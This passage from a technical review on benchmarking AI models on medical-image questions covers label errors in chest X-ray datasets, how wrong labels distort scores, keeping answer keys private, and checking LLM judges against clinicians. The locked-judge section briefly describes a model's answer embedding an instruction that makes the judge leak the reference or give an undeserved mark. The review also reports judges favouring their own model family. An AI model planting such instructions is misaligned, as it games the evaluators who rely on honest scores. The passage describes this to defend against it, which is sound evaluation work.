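| Pathology, another scan or follow-up | Wrong diagnoses | Questions that the image cannot answer |

The lowest rate, 0.6%, comes from an audit of the first kind. *MedBenchAgent* (2026) is a system that generates medical benchmarks automatically, and six of 1,000 questions sampled from its output failed. Four of the six asked for a mammogram's BI-RADS category, a standard score of how suspicious it looks, but offered types of finding as the answer options. The reference answer still matched the source annotations in all six, so the 0.6% measures how often questions were badly built, not how often they were wrong about patients.

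Reviewers find more errors when they compare answers with radiology reports. For *3D-RAD* (2025), a set of questions about CT scans, eight graduate students with medical knowledge each compared 75 question-answer pairs with the reports. They flagged 53 pairs as inconsistent, which is about 9% if no two students had the same pairs. The researchers then removed a flagged pair only if it also scored badly on a quality scale, so some inconsistent pairs may have remained.

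The labels in MIMIC-CXR come from software that reads the radiology reports. *ModaLens* (2026) compared a sample of these labels with those of a radiologist who had read the same reports, and the two sets agreed 94.3% of the time. But most labels are negative, and the radiologist disagreed with about 23% of the software's positive labels.

The disagreement is much larger when radiologists look at the images. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with equal numbers from six categories. They agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall and 20% to 40% of those for pneumothorax.

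These figures overstate the error rate of the datasets as a whole, because the sample contained far more positive labels than a typical set of images. Agreement was between 15% and 40% for lung cancer, one of the six categories. The labelling software's standard list has "lung lesion" instead, so some of those disagreements may come from the difference in name. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding.

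Still, many of the labels seem to be wrong. When at least one radiologist rejected a label, the researchers checked the original report, which supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert. The software had often turned a sentence such as "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" into a positive label for pneumonia. Outside researchers can't repeat this check for ChestX-ray14, another widely used collection with more than 112,000 images, because its reports are not public.

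Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake, findings that the labels miss, in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026). They selected 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies, half with an enlarged heart and half without, according to radiologists who had both the images and the reports. The dataset's labels marked 14 of the 1,080 enlarged hearts. The report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in only 55 of the 1,066 missed cases. In the rest, the report did not mention one, which the researchers counted as a negative label.

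A miss rate of 99% is far above the 43.8% of enlarged hearts that Kobayashi and colleagues found missing from CheXpert reports. Part of the gap may be because the study left out intensive care patients and portable X-rays. The radiologists may also have called a heart enlarged more readily than the doctors who wrote the reports. The result does not apply to every finding, since the labels agreed better with the radiologists on pleural effusion (kappa 0.32) than on enlarged hearts (kappa 0.01).

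Language models can now do some of this auditing. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an AI agent that rechecked MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations in text form. Five independent runs flagged 279 of 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians reviewed some of the results. One original answer used a formula that counted the same value twice. Some questions had no valid answer, and the researchers suggest keeping them with the gold answer changed to "not applicable".

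That approach suits arithmetic, which a program can check. With images, disagreement among experts limits what any audit can establish. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), labels derived from reports agreed with each of two radiologists almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with each other. An audit that relied on only one of them would have counted every disagreement between that radiologist and the labels as a label error.

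### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of the labels on yes-or-no questions is wrong, and the model is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. A model with true accuracy *a* earns a mark in two ways: it is right and so is the label, or both are wrong, which on a yes-or-no question means they match. Its measured accuracy is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

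If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10).

| True accuracy | Score with 5% of labels wrong | Score with 10% of labels wrong | Share of marked errors that are really label errors (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 68% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 31% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 21% |

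Label errors multiply the measured gap between any two models by 1 − 2*e*, so with 10% of labels wrong, a 10-point lead becomes 8 points. The last column shows why label errors matter more as models improve. At that same error rate, when a model that is right 95% of the time loses a mark, the label is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

On open questions, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the second term is nearly zero and the score is about *a*(1 − *e*). All of this assumes a grader that makes no mistakes, and a real grader would add errors of its own.

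The correction for grader errors also works for label errors if the label error rate, *e*, replaces both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. Even a perfect model should score only about 1 − *e*, so a score well above that means either that the audit overestimated the label errors or that the model is reproducing them.

### When the model and the label share a mistake

Models often learn from labels produced the same way as the test labels, so they may learn the same mistakes. If radiologists at a hospital tend not to mention small effusions, a model trained on their reports may learn to answer "no effusion" when the effusion is small. That answer will count as correct on a test set made from the same hospital's reports.

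To allow for this, let *g* be the model's true accuracy on correctly labelled questions and *b* its true accuracy on wrongly labelled ones. Then

*m* = (1 − *e*)*g* + *e*(1 − *b*)

Suppose again that 10% of labels are wrong. A model that reads every image correctly has *g* = *b* = 100% and scores 90%. A model that has learned all the dataset's mistakes has *g* = 100% and *b* = 0. It reads only 90% of the images correctly but scores 100%, 10 points above the better model. Independent label errors shrink the gaps between models, but errors that a model shares with the labels can reverse the ranking.

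The audit of enlarged hearts is an extreme example. The dataset's labels marked only 16 of the 2,160 hearts as enlarged, and the radiologists disagreed with 2 of those. A model that always answered "not enlarged" would score 99.3% against the dataset's labels, although the radiologists would agree with it only about half the time. A model that agreed with the radiologists on every image would score 50.6% against the same labels.

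In their knee study, Baltay and colleagues looked for mistakes shared by their AI model and the public labels and did not find them. The model matched the public label on 17 of the 28 images (61%) where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). A model that had learned the labels' mistakes should have matched the labels about as often in both groups. But the researchers had chosen the images to include fixed numbers of each type of model error, so the sample can't show how the model behaves in general.

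Their results do show how much a conclusion can depend on the labels. When the students' answers were scored against the public labels, the AI model's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a clear improvement. When they were scored against the panel's grades, on the 27 images the panel did not find doubtful, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Counting all the doubtful knees as healthy, or all as diseased, did not show a clear benefit either.

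### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

Benchmark makers often make a test harder by keeping only the questions that some model got wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the label is wrong, so this filter keeps mislabelled questions and discards good ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult everyday images, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that a recheck had flagged as mislabelled.

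The B-Clean filter removes medical image questions that any of the compared models can answer without the image, which could also raise the share of wrong gold answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong gold answer. The filter might remove 75% of the correctly labelled questions but only 40% of the mislabelled ones, since a sensible guess is less likely to match a wrong answer. About 238 correctly labelled questions and 30 mislabelled ones would remain, so the share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to 11%. Experts should recheck the questions that remain after filtering, even if the original set passed an audit.

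## How can an evaluation protect the answer key and still grade accurately?

An evaluator can give the judge the reference answers without exposing them to anyone else, but must control where the judge runs, what leaves that machine and how often developers can request a score. Accurate grading also requires a key that covers the answers models actually give, and a judge that clinicians have checked.

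Evaluators can combine four designs. The last two protect the accuracy of the score more than the secrecy of the key.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A locked judge that sees the key and returns only a verdict | The key, from developers and outside companies | The judge can't check the image, and developers don't learn why an answer failed |
| A private test server | The key, and also the images if the models run on the server | Computers and staff, and some models can't run there |
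| Grading without the key, then again with it | The score, from mistakes in the key | Clinicians' time |
| A checklist of required facts | The score, from the judge's guesses about what an answer may leave out | More expert work on each question |

### A locked judge

The simplest design is a text-only judge on a machine that the evaluator controls. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and only its verdict leaves the machine. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* comes close to this design by prompting the judge to reply with one word, yes or no. Butsanets and colleagues have their judge write a short reasoning step first, and in their worked example that step repeats the reference answer. Such reasoning helps evaluators find grading mistakes, but it should be kept in a log that only they can read.

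A program should enforce the one-word limit, because the judge may not follow it. The candidate answer comes from someone else's model and could contain an instruction to the judge, such as a request to repeat the reference. If a program discards everything except "yes" or "no", the instruction can't extract the reference, though it might still lead the judge to give an undeserved mark. Giving the judge only the final answer, up to a fixed length, makes such tricks harder and removes the explanations that made judges more lenient in the experiments by Cai and colleagues.

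Locking the judge also means using the same model and prompt for every system under test, though verdicts can still vary. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied when a hospital could accept a model's answers to image questions without review. They ran their judge, GPT-5-mini, twice on 200 answers with identical instructions, and 5.5% of the verdicts changed. Rewording the instructions changed 4% to 6%, about as many as chance alone did. Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict should reduce this variation. Using an open model with saved weights also avoids unannounced changes by a provider.

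The main drawback is that a text-only judge can check answers only against the key, so the key has to record details such as the size and position of a pneumothorax.

### Private test servers

A private test server holds both the answer key and the grader, and returns only scores. ReXrank's *Open-Source Radiology Report Generation Leaderboard* ranks models that write chest X-ray reports. Developers download the official scoring script and try it on public data. When a model works well enough on the MIMIC-CXR test set, they submit it for official scoring on a private set of 10,000 studies from several US medical centers. ReXrank scores the reports with formulas that measure their similarity to the reference reports, so it can publish the grading method without revealing the key.

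The private set can change the ranking. In late 2024, a Stanford model trained on the public CheXpert Plus dataset ranked first of 16 on that dataset but eighth on the private one. The model may have learned patterns specific to CheXpert Plus, or the hospitals in the private set may write their reports differently.

Servers differ in how much test data they give teams. In REG2025, a report-writing challenge, teams submit a file with a report for every test image, according to the challenge's *Submission evaluation* page. They therefore have the images and could ask their own experts to write the reports. Under RARE26's *Algorithm Submission Guide*, teams instead upload a container, a package with the model and everything it needs to run. EvalAI, a platform that hosts AI challenges, can fetch such packages and run them on its evaluation server. If the server has no internet connection, the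 images and the answer key can both stay on it.

Evaluators can't use containers to test models that only their makers can run, which include the strongest ones. They have to send the images and questions to the company, ideally under a contract that forbids keeping them. The evaluator still holds the answer key, but a company that kept the questions could pay radiologists to answer them. Replacing some of the questions after each round reduces the advantage this would give.

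Servers also need to limit submissions, because total scores still reveal some of the key. A test with 500 yes-or-no questions has 501 possible scores, so one score reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. The whole key contains up to 500 bits, one per question, so a team would need at least 56 submissions to be sure of recovering all of it. REG2025 allows each team two submissions, which would reveal at most about 18 bits on a test like this. Caltech's *CS 156b Spring 2025-2026*, a course challenge on radiographs, shows teams their scores on a public test set but hides their private scores until the challenge ends, so teams can't use the private scores to adjust their models.

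### Grading without the key, then with it

A locked judge and a private server both grade by the key even where the key is wrong. To find those errors, an evaluator can have two judges grade every answer in separate conversations. The first sees the image but not the reference, and the second is a text-only judge that has the reference. Clinicians then review the cases where the two grades differ.

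Clinicians would have too many cases to review. Suppose the model under test is right half the time and the judge with the key makes no mistakes. At the error rates Cai and colleagues measured without a reference, even their best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would disagree with the key on 24% of answers, or 120 out of 500, and most of these would be its own mistakes. With ten models to test, clinicians would have to review about 1,200 answers. Procedures such as MirageCheck make reference-free judges less likely to accept wrong answers, but not by enough to solve this.

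A version that takes less work checks the questions instead of the answers. Several strong models from different families answer each question once, without access to the key. If at least two give the same answer and it contradicts the key, a radiologist looks at the image. The radiologist's workload doesn't grow with the number of models under test. This will miss errors in the key that the models also make, so the radiologist should also review a random sample of the other questions.

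Comparing two graders can be an efficient way to find grading errors. *Adapt or Calibrate?* compared its judge with a string-matching program on 128,613 answers to closed questions, which were multiple-choice or had short fixed answers. The two disagreed on 2,682 answers. One author reviewed 150 of these and found the judge right in 91.3%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues estimate that the judge was wrong on about 0.18% of all the closed answers. But this estimate assumes that the judge was right whenever the program agreed with it.

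Clinicians should also make their decision before they see the key, or they may anchor on it. If they decide the key is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and regrade every model. Regrading only the reviewed answers would favor the models with the most reviewed answers.

### Checklists of required facts

LLM judges are poor at noticing what an answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this with notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Many doctors now use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and the usual automatic check is a judge that compares the note with the transcript. The researchers work at Composo, a company that runs such a judge.

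The researchers took notes they had checked against the transcripts and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. The main test used 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. Eight versions of a judge scored each flawed note and its original. For added or altered facts, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

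In practice, a judge grades one note without seeing its paired version. The best of the eight versions by the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission, barely more than the 6.5% of intact notes it flagged. Asking judges to consider completeness mostly made them stricter. On a separate set of medical texts with errors that physicians had labelled, adding that instruction raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%.

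Listing the facts first worked better. Fox and colleagues built a procedure with four steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one.
3. The judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. A fixed rule turns those results into a decision about the note.

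This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with 2.7% false alarms. When the researchers let the judge reason, a single prompt telling it to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods missed most of the omissions and did worst when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

A benchmark has an advantage over this setup because experts can write the list in advance, so the judge only has to check the answer against it. The study suggests that each item should be a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the answer place the pneumothorax on the right?" The researchers attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to judging each fact separately.

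The list should also be short. One simple method extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged a note if any were missing. It flagged 98.7% of the intact notes, because no real note includes every fact. Experts, not the judge, should decide which items are essential. When two models rated the importance of the same facts without written criteria, their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts.

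HealthBench uses the same approach for long answers, with roughly ten physician-written criteria per conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a good answer shouldn't contain. This scoring suits advice, which can be good in some ways and poor in others, but it suits the pneumothorax question less well. If naming the disease earned 5 points, the correct side 5 and the wrong side −4, "left pneumothorax" would still score 1 out of 10. When facts determine treatment, an answer that fails one essential item should fail as a whole.

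### How researchers have checked their judges

Evaluators still need to compare the judge's verdicts with people's to find out how often it is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 text-only medical questions in German, each answered by five models. Ten physicians graded all the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

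| Study | Answers checked | Who checked them | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butsanets and colleagues | 380 | Two reviewers | 90.6% |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, closed questions | 128,613 | A string-matching program | 97.9% |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, free-form answers | 200 | One author without medical expertise | 96.5% |
| *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* | 125 | One expert | 80% for the study's main judge |
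| Philipp and colleagues | About 1,000 | Ten physicians | 87.8% for the best judge |

These percentages aren't comparable. The 97.9% comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade without a judge, so it gives little indication of how well the judge handles paraphrases.

The 96.5% agreement also makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because half the sampled answers were ones it had accepted. On PATH-VQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the judge accepted only 18% of the open answers. The sample included 50 PATH-VQA answers that the judge had rejected, and the person checking would have accepted 3 of them. That is 6% of the rejected answers, or 4.9% of all open answers when scaled to the full benchmark. The judge rightly accepted 17.6%, so it rejected 4.9/(4.9 + 17.6), or about 22%, of the correct answers. This estimate rests on three answers and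 could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 43%, but 96% agreement on that dataset doesn't rule out the judge rejecting a large share of correct answers.

A non-expert can tell that "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" answers a question whose reference is "heart", but deciding whether two pathology terms mean the same thing takes a clinician. No clinician reviewed these labels. All seven disagreements in the sample were on four types of question, including organ and position questions, and those four types made up only 45 of the 200 answers.

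The 80% is too low, for the opposite reason. The sample is heavy in disputed answers and includes only 35 of the 410 answers that all three of the study's judges had rejected. If each of those 35 is counted about twelve times, so that together they represent all 410, the main judge, Qwen3-4B, agreed with the expert on 93% to 95% of answers. It still rejected 25% to 34% of the correct ones. Both results are ranges because the expert overruled the three judges on 1 of the 70 answers on which they had been unanimous, and that answer counts about twelve times if they had rejected it.

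That sample also shows that checking where the judges disagree is a good way to find doubtful verdicts. The expert agreed with 69 of the 70 unanimous verdicts, so most of the mistakes were probably among the answers the judges disagreed on.

Butsanets and colleagues gave their reviewers two useful additional options, "don't know" and "response more precise than ground truth". The researchers counted the more precise responses as correct, but the reviewers worked from the text alone, so they couldn't tell whether the extra detail fitted the image. The "don't know" cases, about 6% of the total, counted as incorrect. Since the judge and the reviewers disagreed on only 9.4% of answers, counting the "don't know" cases differently could change the result noticeably.

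### Agreement without caution

On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, the best judge in MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. That average is a fairer comparison for the judge than the average kappa between pairs of physicians, 0.612, because a majority is more stable than one person's opinion.

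The judges abstained much less often than the physicians, though. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed best with the physicians, graded all 19,000 answers without abstaining once. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since most of the physicians worked in neurology and the questions covered medicine generally. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority on 12% of the answers and flagged none of them as doubtful, so an evaluation can't rely on a judge like this to identify the answers a clinician should check.

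Of the five judges that graded their own answers, four also scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. Most judges also favored other models from their own family, by 4 to 12 points, so using a different model from the same company may not be enough to avoid self-preference.

### What a sound check needs

Clinicians should do the checking. They should see the image but not know which model wrote the answer or what the judge decided. At least two should grade each answer. They need options for "can't tell", "the reference looks wrong" and "more precise than the reference". If they choose the last, they should also record whether the extra detail is correct.

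A random sample of about 400 answers, half accepted by the judge and half rejected, gives usable estimates. If clinicians overturn 10 of the 200 acceptances, the true share of acceptances that are mistaken is probably between 3% and 9%. The evaluator must then scale the results to the full benchmark, as in the PATH-VQA example.

The sample should cover every model under test. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari et al., 2026) tested judges on French medical questions and found that the judges' agreement with experts varied substantially with the model that wrote the answers. But a sample of 400 answers from ten models has only 20 accepted and 20 rejected answers per model. If clinicians overturn 1 of 20, the true overturn rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. A sample this size is enough to spot a judge that fails badly on one model, but not to correct each model's score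 separately.

A random sample will contain few of the hardest cases, so evaluators should write a second set and report it separately. For the pneumothorax question, it should include:

- the wrong side, both sides and no side;
- a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference;
- extra details, some right and some wrong;
- a denial, such as "no pneumothorax", and a hedge, such as "pneumothorax or a large cyst";
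- a list of several diagnoses, one of them correct;
- a patient with unusual anatomy, such as a heart on the right side;
- a deliberately swapped reference, to test whether the judge follows the key.

### A protocol for 500 questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to test ten models on 500 open questions about medical images. The evaluator also writes 50 practice questions, which are public from the start.

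| Step | Who does it | What they see | What they don't see | What the evaluator logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the key | Two radiologists, and a third to settle disagreements | The image and question | Any model's answer; the first two also don't see each other's drafts | Both drafts and the final entry |
| 2. Fix the rules | The evaluator | The key and the practice answers | The models' answers to the 500 questions | The prompt, the judges' versions and a fingerprint of the key |
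| 3. Answer | The ten models | The image and question | The key, the verdicts and the scores | Each answer, with the model's version and settings |
| 4. Grade | Two text-only judges | The question, the key entry and the final answer | The image, the model's name and the other judge's verdict | A verdict on every checklist item |
| 5. Review | Two clinicians | The image, question and answer, and then the key entry | The model's name, the judges' verdicts and each other's | Their verdicts before and after seeing the key |
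| 6. Correct the key | The third radiologist | The image and the disputed entry | Which models would gain | Every change and the reason for it |

In step 1, the radiologists write each entry in the same format as the rewritten pneumothorax reference. The fingerprint in step 2 is a short code that a program calculates from the whole key. The evaluator publishes it before testing starts. Nobody can recover the key from it, but any later change to the key would produce a different code.

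In step 3, models that fit in a container run on a machine with no internet connection. The others run on their makers' servers under a contract that forbids storing the questions. Each model gets one attempt per question. The evaluator also runs each one once without the images, to find out how many questions the model can answer from the text alone.

The two judges in step 4 are open models that run on the evaluator's own machines. They come from different families, and neither is related to a model under test. A program combines their verdicts on the checklist items into a single grade. If the judges disagree, or the answer contains a finding that the entry doesn't mention, the answer goes to the clinicians.

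Ten models produce 5,000 answers. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Qwen3-4B disagreed with one other judge on 5.2% of answers and with another on 7.8%. At those rates, the clinicians would grade 260 to 390 disputed answers, any others with unlisted findings, and the random sample of 400. If each answer takes each clinician two minutes, the disputed answers and the sample would take up to about 53 hours in total. The third radiologist also reviews every question where several models gave the same answer and it contradicts the key. After any correction, the judges regrade all ten models on that question.

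The random sample then provides the judges' error rates. Suppose the judges accepted 2,000 of the 5,000 answers and rejected 3,000, and the clinicians overturned 4 of the 200 sampled acceptances and 8 of the 200 sampled rejections. Scaled up to all 5,000 answers, that is 40 mistaken acceptances and 120 mistaken rejections. The number of correct answers is therefore 2,000 − 40 + 120 = 2,080, which makes the models' average accuracy 41.6% rather than the 40% based on the judges' grades. The judges accepted 40 of the 2,920 wrong answers (1.4%) and rejected 120 of the 2,080 correct ones (5.8%). With error rates this low, correcting the scores adds little uncertainty.

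The evaluator releases the practice questions with their complete key entries, the grading prompt, the code, the names and versions of the judges, and the fingerprint. The 500 images and questions, the key, the judges' reasoning and the verdicts on individual answers stay private, but outside auditors can inspect them on the evaluator's premises. Developers receive one total score per version of their model, after the evaluator has graded all ten.

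The published results include each model's score before and after correction, with its margin of error. On 500 questions, that margin is about 4 percentage points either way, before allowing for grading errors. The results also include the score without images, the judges' two error rates, the results on the hard cases, the number of answers the clinicians couldn't settle and the number of changes to the answer key.
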